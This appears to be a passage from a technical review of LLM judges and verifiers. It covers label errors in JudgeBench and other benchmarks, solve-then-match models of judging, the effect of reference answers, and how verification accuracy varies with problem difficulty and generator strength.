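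Selecting pairs by the judges' own failures is harder to defend. Jiang and colleagues sorted their pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many of the leading judges got them right. On newly written code, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 95.2% on the easy pairs and 36.6% on the hard ones. Even if ten judges all guessed, sorting pairs this way would produce an "easy" group with scores well above 50% and a "hard" group with scores well below, so the 36.6% doesn't mean that the model prefers broken programs. The overall scores don't have this problem.

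### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a judge that picks the truly correct answer loses the point. Suppose a judge has true accuracy a, and a share e of the pairs have their labels reversed. If the two are unrelated, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(a − ½)

Wrong labels therefore multiply the distance between a judge's accuracy and 50% by 1 − 2e. With 9% of labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 91%, and one with 75% true accuracy would score 70.5%. About 42% of the labels would have to be wrong to make an 80% judge look like a 55% judge. Two-order scores also fall, and the judge in the worked example above would drop from 56% to 52%.

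JudgeBench's procedure probably selects for mislabeled questions. If a question's answer key is wrong and GPT-4o consistently gives the true answer, every sample fails the check and the question is dropped. If GPT-4o gives the true answer in some samples and the key's wrong answer in others, the question stays in with its label reversed. The second check, by GPT-4o-mini, would not catch the error because it used the same key.

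Similar selection has caused problems in image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, which consists of images that earlier models had failed to classify. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images that the audit identified as mislabelled. Auditors use this link between model failures and wrong labels to find mistakes. In *RankJudge* (2026), annotators start with pairs that nearly all judges get wrong or that split the judges evenly.

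#### Audits of the labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven test sets using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how the chance of getting an item right changes with ability. Their curve for item i and a model with ability θ is

P(match the key) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

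Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, aᵢ sets how steep the curve is, and cᵢ is the floor for weak models. The ceiling dᵢ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. If 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, and the method flags the item.

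Some of the results bear directly on the near-chance scores:

| Test set | Part | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Knowledge | 14 of 97 (14%) |
| JudgeBench | Reasoning | 3 of 66 (5%) |
| JudgeBench | Mathematics | 3 of 41 (7%) |
| JudgeBench | Coding | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions | 23 of 112 (21%) |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | Chat | 112 of 349 (32%) |
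| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | Code | 69 of 576 (12%) |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | Mathematics | 35 of 1,385 (3%) |

This comes to about 9% when weighted by the size of JudgeBench's four categories. A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because strong models can all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as an incorrect label. Across all the test sets, a check based on GPT-5.4 classified 81% of flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

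The knowledge figure is high compared with the error rate expert review found in MMLU, from which the harder MMLU-Pro was built. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) counts 9 flawed questions among 373 reviewed by experts (2.4%). *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU as a whole and describes GPQA Diamond as substantially cleaner. Land and Bikel found errors in MMLU-Pro's answer keys that had been copied into later test sets without correction.

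Suspect labels also change how to interpret some scores from other tests. In RewardBench 2, models scored lowest on precise instructions, where about one label in five is suspect, so the low scores are weaker evidence that natural errors are hard to catch. RM-Bench's chat pairs match a short correct answer with a detailed one that contains a planted error, and strong models often judged the detailed answer better overall. Bad labels cannot explain the 28.4% that Skywork's reward model scored on the corresponding mathematics pairs, because the audit flagged only 3% of those pairs.

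Wrong labels can also raise the scores of judges that agree with them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading reward model on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels in the preference tests, while its peers agreed with 38%. This may be because its training data overlapped with the tests or because its developers tuned it too closely to them, but Land and Bikel could not tell which.

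#### Checking the disputed pairs by hand

Li and colleagues had one member of their team review every JudgeBench pair that GPT-6 or JEV got wrong according to the labels, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. The two judges disagreed on 69 of these pairs. The reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of them and with JEV on one, and could not decide on 11. Both judges got the other 15 pairs wrong according to the labels. The reviewer agreed with the label on four of those and with the judges on one, and could not decide on ten.

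The reviewer confirmed few of GPT-6's apparent errors. GPT-6 disagreed with the key on 24 of the 350 pairs. Both judges missed 15 of these, and only GPT-6 missed the other nine. The reviewer sided with JEV only once, so at most one of those nine labels had the reviewer's support. Adding the four labels the reviewer confirmed among the 15 gives at most five confirmed errors. The undecided pairs could be ambiguous, or too hard for one reviewer working across many subjects.

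The same review suggests that 9% may be slightly too high an estimate of JudgeBench's label error rate. GPT-6 disagreed with only 6.9% of the labels, fewer than a perfect judge would if 9% were wrong.

Bad labels matter most when judges score near the top of the scale. Li and colleagues found a clear case in HaluEval, a test of whether an answer agrees with the supplied evidence. A reviewer checked 26 answers that both judges had apparently misjudged and found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them. With the labels corrected, GPT-6 scored 98.3% on a sample of 240 answers, up from about 87%.

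*From Small to Large* (2026) found a smaller effect in an audit of medical exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions, mostly ones that the tested models disagreed on or failed, and a second reviewer tried to defend the published answer key each time. The reviewers rejected 125 keys as wrong, outdated or otherwise flawed. Dropping those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. Agreement among models on a different answer did not always mean the key was bad. There were 94 questions that no model solved and on which at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, but the reviewers rejected only 59 of those keys.

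### Prompts, ties and unfinished verdicts

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both scored higher with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge answer the question itself before judging. A bare prompt therefore measures how well a model judges without first working through the problem. That is a fair test if developers run the judge with a bare prompt, but it underestimates how well the model can judge.

With a weaker model, the reply format can obscure everything else about its judgments. Tan and colleagues ran Mistral-7B-Instruct with both prompts and got nearly equal scores from very different verdicts. Under the bare prompt, it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. Under the Arena-Hard prompt, it called a tie in 618 of 700 and scored 6.6%. If each pair had been shown only once, in random order, the bare-prompt score would have been near 50%.

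Ties are especially common when a judge grades one answer at a time. Jiang and colleagues asked models to score programs from 1 to 5 and then compared the two scores in each pair. Qwen3-14B gave the correct program the higher score in 45.5% of pairs, the lower score in 7.6%, and the same score as the incorrect program in the other 46.9%. Its accuracy is 45.5% if ties count as wrong, 69% if they earn half a point, and 86% if they are excluded. When asked to compare the two programs directly, the same model picked the correct one in 72.4% of pairs.

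A coarse scale discards information that the judge may have. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single score from 1 to 5 with an average over a finer scale, weighted by the probability the judge gave each score. Combined with a similar method for breaking ties, this raised the share of pairwise verdicts that exactly matched the reference by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on model size.

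A newer problem is that judges that reason at length may reach their output limit before giving a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scored 88.3% on a subset of JudgeBench but 83.7% with its output capped at 4,096 tokens. Some of its replies never reached a verdict. If those replies would otherwise have been as accurate as the rest, the drop could be explained by about one in twenty being unfinished. Tan and colleagues used the same limit for the Arena-Hard prompt, but gave a judge one chance to continue if it had not reached a verdict.

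Technical failures have a similar effect. Li and colleagues counted every invalid reply as an error, and Qwen3.6 27B failed to return a valid reply to 174 of 5,172 items. Many of those failures came from the hosting service rather than the model's judgment.

### What remains after the corrections

If GPT-4o with the bare prompt contradicted itself on 18% of pairs, as the larger Skywork critic did, its score of 50.9% would rise to roughly 60% when each pair is judged in a single order. If 9% of the labels are also wrong, it would score about 62% against correct labels. If a judge either finds the decisive error or guesses, that means GPT-4o found the error in roughly 24% of pairs. No published measurement confirms this figure, and it doesn't account for the handicap of judging its own answers.

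The reward models provide a check that needs no assumption about contradictions. They scored between 59.4% and 64.3% on the same pairs, which means, after the same correction for labels, that they found the error in roughly 23% to 35% of pairs. So "little better than guessing" was too harsh for JudgeBench as a whole, but these judges still missed the decisive error in most pairs. The near-chance description is most accurate for code that the judge cannot run and for reward models on graduate-level science.

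Results from later models show that this was a real limit of the older judges. Li and colleagues tested later models on the original 350 pairs, showing each pair once and asking only for a verdict with probabilities. GPT-4.1 got 71.7% right, GPT-5.2 88.9% and GPT-6 Astra 93.1%. The pairs, labels and scoring rule were the same for all three, so the 21-point gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra must come from the judges. GPT-6 Astra's score also shows that nearly all of the pairs contain enough information to decide them.

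JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so the newer models might have been trained on its pairs. The manual review offers some evidence against simple memorization. A judge that had memorized the labels would tend to repeat the wrong ones too, but GPT-6 disagreed with the key on nine pairs where JEV agreed with it, and the reviewer sided with the key on at most one of them. Nine pairs are too few to be conclusive.

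To separate a judge's inability from the effects of measurement, a test should report:

- **Verdicts in each order.** The shares of pairs that the judge got right twice, wrong twice, contradicted or tied allow readers to calculate both kinds of score and the right baseline for each.
- **Completed verdicts.** Raj and colleagues advise checking how many replies finish and can be read, at the same output limit that developers will use in training.
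- **Independent questions.** Ten pairs from one question carry less information than ten pairs from ten questions, and the error bars should reflect that.
- **Results for more than one generator.** Otherwise a judge's weakness on its own answers can look like a general one.
- **A label audit that includes randomly chosen pairs.** Reviewing only the pairs that judges miss corrects labels that count against them and leaves in place those that count in their favour.
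- **Separate error rates for single-answer verifiers.** Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. They use a small set of human labels to set plausible limits on both rates, then refine the estimates with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled.

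## Do judges fail because they cannot solve the problem themselves?

A judge that cannot solve a problem has little to check other answers against. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student grading an exam question they could not answer, without an answer key. Taken strictly, this means a judge can grade answers only to problems it can solve.

The evidence suggests that judges fail partly because they cannot solve the problem themselves. They do much worse on problems they cannot solve, and giving them a correct reference answer removes most of the difference. But they also misjudge many problems they can solve, and for some tasks checking an answer takes far less ability than finding one.

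### The same models as solvers and as judges

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves, then compared the results with the models' accuracy as judges under the Arena-Hard prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions a model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
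| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 67.9 / 54.1 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

For three of the four models, the overall solving and judging scores are within about two points, and Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. Four models are a small sample for that conclusion, and similar scores do not mean similar ability, because guessing helps a judge more than a solver. A solver that guesses scores 10% on questions with ten options and almost nothing on programming problems, while a judge that guesses once and sticks to its guess scores 50%. Guessing may account for much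 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's higher score as a judge.

The four models were better at judging than at solving in mathematics, by 5 to 27 points, and worse at judging than at solving in coding, by 14 to 38 points. Both categories are small, but the direction in each is the same for every model.

A likely reason is that a maths solution usually ends in a value that the judge can compare with its own result. Correct programs can look quite different from each other, so a judge can't tell which of two programs will fail on some unusual input just by writing a working one itself.

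### A simple model: solve, then match

Suppose a judge works out its own answer and picks the candidate that matches it. With probability p, the judge reaches the right answer and chooses correctly. With probability q, it makes the same mistake as the wrong candidate and chooses that one. Otherwise its answer matches neither candidate, and it guesses. Its accuracy is

p + ½ × (1 − p − q) = ½ + ½ × (p − q)

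This is only an illustration, since real judges also respond to style and sometimes spot a bad step without solving the whole problem. It does show how much depends on the kind of mistake a judge makes. The judge in this table always solves 40% of the problems:

| p | q | Share of guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 40% |

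When a judge makes a different mistake from the candidate's, it still guesses right half the time, but when it makes the same mistake, it always chooses wrongly. In the second row, half of the judge's mistakes match the candidate's, which lowers the accuracy of a judge that solves two problems in five to 55%. Once q exceeds p, accuracy drops below 50%, and reversing the judge's verdicts would make them more accurate.

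#### Evidence that models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading other models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Each "judge" overrated models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had given it. This effect was strongest for models from the same provider or family as the judge. The judge underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions it had missed.

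This experiment shows that q is well above zero for many pairs of models. It assumes that a judge grades by comparing answers with its own, so it doesn't measure how closely a real LLM judge follows that procedure. On JudgeBench, q is probably highest when GPT-4o is the judge, because the wrong candidates are GPT-4o's own mistakes.

#### Evidence that judges guess

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 judges kept the same verdict after the two answers swapped places. The judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench than on three tests of summaries, long-form answers and general helpfulness. They interpret the inconsistency as random guessing.

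Their figures for one open judge, CompassJudger-7B, allow a rough estimate of p and q. It chose correctly in both orders on 49.1% of the JudgeBench pairs and contradicted itself on 31.1%, which leaves 19.7% on which it was wrong both times. The estimate depends on how the judge guesses:

- If it flips a fresh coin each time, half of its guesses produce contradictions. It then guesses on 62% of pairs, with p at 34% and q at 4%.
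- If it guesses by position, every guess produces a contradiction. It then guesses on only 31% of pairs, with p at 49% and q at 20%.

In both cases p − q is about 29 points, which gives a single-order accuracy of 65%. The figures fit both descriptions, but either way this judge's misses include many consistent wrong choices or a lot of guessing.

### Problems that judges can solve but still misjudge

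Under the model, a judge's accuracy can never be lower than p. In the worst case, the judge's wrong answers all match the wrong candidate, so q is 1 − p and the formula gives exactly p. On JudgeBench's coding problems, all four models scored below p. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems, so solving and matching should have given it between 88% and 94% accuracy as a judge, but it scored 64.3%.

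Scoring each pair in both orders does not explain the shortfall. Even if Claude had solved every problem again from scratch for each order, it would have been right both times on at least 0.881², or 78%, of the pairs. Its failures on code must therefore have come largely from something other than an inability to solve the problems.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the same shortfall question by question on pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations. Across several generative reward models, those that were better at solving the problems were also better judges on average. Putting the true answer in the prompt raised every model's judging accuracy to about 95%, which suggests that not knowing the answer had been the main obstacle. Yet without the answer, the models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly when asked directly.

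The shortfall was larger on harder questions. Among the problems it had solved, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct misjudged 33.7% of those from MATH and 44.5% of those from the graduate-level GPQA, where random guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions may explain part of this. The models also sampled their outputs at random, so one that solved a problem on the first attempt could fail to solve it again while judging.

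Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between solving and judging to models solving problems less well when they are asked to judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before giving a verdict, with half the reward for a good solution and half for the right verdict. Its accuracy on the correctness pairs rose from 56.7% to 65.5%. This training narrowed the gap by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict was rewarded, so the model had evidently not been using all of its solving ability when it judged.

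#### A confounder in the comparison

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, question how strong the link between solving and judging is. They had 11 models mark single answers as correct or incorrect on 21 tasks. At first the link looked very strong. Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score as a judge was 88.8 on MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on those it had missed. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

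Much of that difference may not reflect judging ability. Questions that the judge can answer tend to be easy, so most of the answers it has to mark are correct. A judge that accepts every answer, without distinguishing right from wrong, gets an F1 of 89 if 80% of the answers are correct and 33 if 20% are. These scores almost match Llama's.

The judges in the study leaned towards accepting answers. Mistral Large 2 overestimated the share of correct MMLU-Pro answers by 22 percentage points, and even the least lenient judge overestimated it by 11. Judges did well when the answer was correct, whether or not they could solve the question. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of the answer's correctness from both solving and judging. They conclude that the two abilities are only weakly correlated. When a judge had its own answer as a reference, the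 correlation rose by 0.35 on average.

Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by testing judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, where a judge gets no credit for accepting both.

### What a reference answer changes

Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, of which 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 were new ones on business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer against a reference solution written or corrected by people, and a single error made the answer wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

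Five of the models then served as judges, given either no reference answer, their own answer, or the human answer. The table shows their agreement with the analysts on pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. "Solved" and "failed" indicate whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Solved: none | Solved: own | Solved: human | Failed: none | Failed: own | Failed: human |
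|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges had much lower agreement on questions they had failed to solve than on those they had solved. The failed questions may have been harder, but a human reference raised GPT-4o's agreement on them from 0.28 to 0.80. Since the pairs were the same, GPT-4o could tell the answers apart once it had the right answer.

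The effect of a judge's own answer fits the solve-and-match model, in which committing to an answer helps a judge when the answer is right and hurts it otherwise. For all five judges, the judge's own answer raised agreement on questions it had solved and lowered agreement on those it had failed, though the drops are small compared with the uncertainty.

The strict claim does not hold, however. GPT-4o scored 0.28 on questions it had failed, clearly above zero, so it sometimes recognized the better answer without being able to produce it. Some of that score may have come from recognizing a stronger model's style, because different models wrote the two answers in each pair. Conversely, Qwen 2.5 7B without a reference was barely better than chance even on questions it had solved.

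A good reference can matter more than a stronger judge. When marking single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. When comparing pairs, Qwen with human references (0.56) beat GPT-4o with no reference (0.47) but not GPT-4o with its own answers (0.64).

A reference helps judges because it is correct, not because a person wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.46 when judges had no reference, 0.61 when they had GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and 0.69 when they had human-written references. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A deliberately wrong reference led judges to reject correct answers, and agreement fell to 0.21.

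Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers for these MT-Bench questions were incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference answer gives 0 because of a lost minus sign, and includes the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line.

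### When the judge lacks information, not ability

A judge cannot detect some errors from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a question about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. Once it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

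Kumar and colleagues had three models judge whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims, first without the document and then with it. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which equals (1 + J)/2 and is 0.5 for guessing. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

The worst judge with the document did far better than the best judge without it, with a Youden's index of 0.55 against 0.17. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the three judges' balanced accuracy without the document varied by only 0.022. Kumar and colleagues note that testing three judges cannot establish an upper limit on how well judges can do without the document. Still, reasoning cannot recover a fact that the answer leaves out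 unless the judge already knows it.

#### A reference is not the same as a source

Whether a reference answer helps a judge depends on how many answers are acceptable. On HaluEval's factual questions, which each have one correct answer, a judge scored 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 when also given the supporting text, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead. Part of that advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

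On news summaries, the judge became less accurate when it was given a good reference summary along with the article. Its balanced accuracy was 0.565 with only the summary being judged and 0.769 with the article, but it fell to 0.618 when the reference was added. Two faithful summaries can include different facts, and the judge treated accurate sentences as errors because the reference did not mention them. The share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%.

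A result on HaluEval suggests that judges compare answers with their own even without a reference. A judge that saw the question but not the supporting text flagged 54% of correct answers as errors, compared with 20% when it did not see the question. Kumar and colleagues think that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and reject any that differed. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts were also worded differently.

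### When checking is easier than solving

One objection is that checking a solution should take less ability than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but multiplying 83 by 97 confirms them at once. A completed sudoku is also easy to check. In these cases, a short, reliable procedure can verify the solution without repeating the search.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that, for some problems, a language model can learn to check solutions it cannot produce. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking one only requires confirming that each link exists and that no point is missing or repeated. After training, a model with a billion parameters reliably distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones but could not generate any valid cycles.

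Recognizing a fact can also be easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates this gap from the computational one and compares it to picking a name from a list instead of remembering it. Judges can gain little from this advantage on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, because the solver also sees a list of options. That may be why GPT-4o and Claude scored only one or two points higher at judging answers to those questions than at answering them.

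For mathematical reasoning, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a solver must find a whole chain of deductions, while a checker need only confirm that each step is valid. This holds only if the solution states every step and the judge assesses each one reliably. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will reject 45% of flawless 30-step solutions if its mistakes are independent. When a solution skips a step, the judge has to work it out, which is part of solving the problem.

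*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers evidence for the objection on open-ended frontier mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and they agreed with human annotators more often than their steps were correct. But a model whose steps are 60% correct can agree with the annotators 60% of the time by accepting every step. Exceeding that rate shows that the models detected some errors, but not that checking was easy for them.

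Programs seem especially easy to check because a computer can run them. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes much of the success of code generation to having a model propose programs and a deterministic check test them. The paper adds that fields without an independent verifier cannot work this way. A judge that only reads the code also lacks such a check, which helps explain why the models in Tan and colleagues' comparison solved coding problems better than they judged them.

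How much easier it is to check an answer than to solve the problem therefore depends on what the answer contains and what the judge can do with it. In the trigonometry example from RM-Bench, the judge can substitute each excluded value into the function and see whether the function is undefined there. The question about the jaw muscle allows no such test, because neither "left" nor "right" comes with anything that would prove it. The judge must already know the anatomy or have a way to look it up, which a judge given only the two answers lacks.

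## Which errors grow as problems get harder and answers come from stronger models?

Verifiers reject correct answers more often on harder problems, and accept wrong answers more often when the answers come from stronger generators. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by having 15 models check one another's answers.

### How the experiment worked

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each served as both generator and verifier. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and covered three domains:

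- 2,347 mathematics problems from eight sets, ranging from grade-school word problems to the AIME competition
- 1,196 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro
- 901 questions in natural language reasoning, from two tests of logical inference (ReClor and FOLIO) and the graduate-level GPQA Diamond

Each of the 15 models answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is the average share of correct answers across the models, so a low score means a hard problem. Each verifier graded up to eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. It graded one answer at a time without a reference solution, writing out its reasoning and ending with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

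Strong generators make most of their errors on hard problems, which could make those errors look harder to catch than they are. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared generators' wrong answers only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and their correct answers only on problems that every generator had got right at least once.

### Harder problems lead to more false rejections

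Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The true positive rate (TPR) rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in all three domains, but the true negative rate (TNR) showed no consistent trend.

The transcripts suggest that this happens because verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare the candidate with it, and on hard problems their own answer is more often wrong. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. Bob now has two balls of the same colour among his six, and the bags end up with the same contents if he picks either of them, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, got this right. GPT-4o counted only the ball that Alice had moved, which should have given 1/6, but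 it arrived at 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reasoning on 5,000 correct answers per difficulty group. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake. The figure is approximate because another model did the labelling, and most of these false rejections remain unexplained.

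The same tendency may also explain why TNR does not fall on hard problems. A verifier with a wrong answer of its own will still reject a candidate with a different wrong answer, and TNR counts that rejection the same as one made for a good reason.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all verifiers showed the same downward trend in all three domains. Their true positive rate, the share of correct answers they accepted, changed much less. It was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators.

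With a TNR of 0.17, even a verifier that accepts every correct answer has a Youden's index of only 0.17. If it marks each answer separately and breaks ties by coin flip, its pairwise accuracy would be at most 58.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the same verifier could reach 84%. A judge that does well on a weak model's mistakes can therefore be close to chance on a strong model's.

Weak generators often make errors that are easy to spot. When asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. Stronger models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so their answers contain no obvious error for a judge to catch.

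To check this explanation, Zhou and colleagues again used GPT-4.1-mini, labelling 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These errors became less frequent as the generators became more capable.

Judges can also adopt a strong model's view of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined wrong answers that judges had accepted on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids. In 89% to 100% of these cases, the judge adopted the proposed rule and reran the proposer's examples without testing the rule on the grid that mattered.

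#### Could something else explain the drop?

Wrong answer keys could produce part of this pattern, because some of a strong generator's answers that are marked wrong may be correct. But they cannot explain most of the drop. If the verifier accepts nearly all correct answers, about three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would have to be correct for a true TNR of 0.68 to be measured as 0.17.

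Similarity between the two models is a more serious confounder, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own, and verifiers helped most when the generator came from a different model family.

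*Verification Mirage* (2026) studied the extreme case, in which a model checks its own answers. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

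Similarity probably contributes to the low figure for Qwen2.5-72B, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because verifiers from other families also did worse as generators improved.

### When does a more capable verifier help?

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, as earlier studies had found. Within narrow ranges of difficulty, the relationship looked quite different:

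| Difficulty score | Domain | Balanced accuracy as verifiers become better solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 (hard) | Mathematics | rises at first, then levels off near 0.65 |
| 0.1–0.3 (hard) | Knowledge | stays flat |
| 0.1–0.3 (hard) | Language reasoning | stays flat, below 0.5 |
| 0.4–0.5 (medium) | All three | rises almost linearly (correlation above 0.9) |
| 0.8–0.9 (easy) | All three | rises linearly, then steeply once verifiers solve about 90% |

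On hard mathematics problems with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both verified answers with a balanced accuracy of around 0.7. Zhou and colleagues think that a verifier must solve problems quite reliably before further improvement in solving makes its verdicts more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, so their solving rates don't explain why their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. Some of the errors they had to catch on those problems were subtle ones from strong generators.

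#### How a verifier can do worse than guessing

The below-chance scores on language reasoning can arise when questions have few options and a verifier solves each question itself, then accepts only the option it chose. Suppose it solves a share s of the questions with m options and spreads its mistakes evenly over the m − 1 wrong ones. Its TPR is then s and its FPR is (1 − s)/(m − 1), so its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ × [s − (1 − s)/(m − 1)]. This is below 0.5 whenever s is less than 1/m, the share that random guessing would solve.

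| Options | Example | Balanced accuracy if s = 0 | Balanced accuracy if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | FOLIO | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | GPQA Diamond | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 10 | MMLU-Pro | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | Open-ended mathematics | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the case with three options and s = 0, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions. The hard group contains only problems that the models solve less than 30% of the time on average, so the models do worse than guessing on any three-option question in it. The below-chance result therefore comes partly from how the group was selected. This also shows why the effect did not appear in mathematics or MMLU-Pro.

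### What this means for choosing among samples

If a share p of a generator's answers are correct, the share correct among those the verifier accepts is

TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

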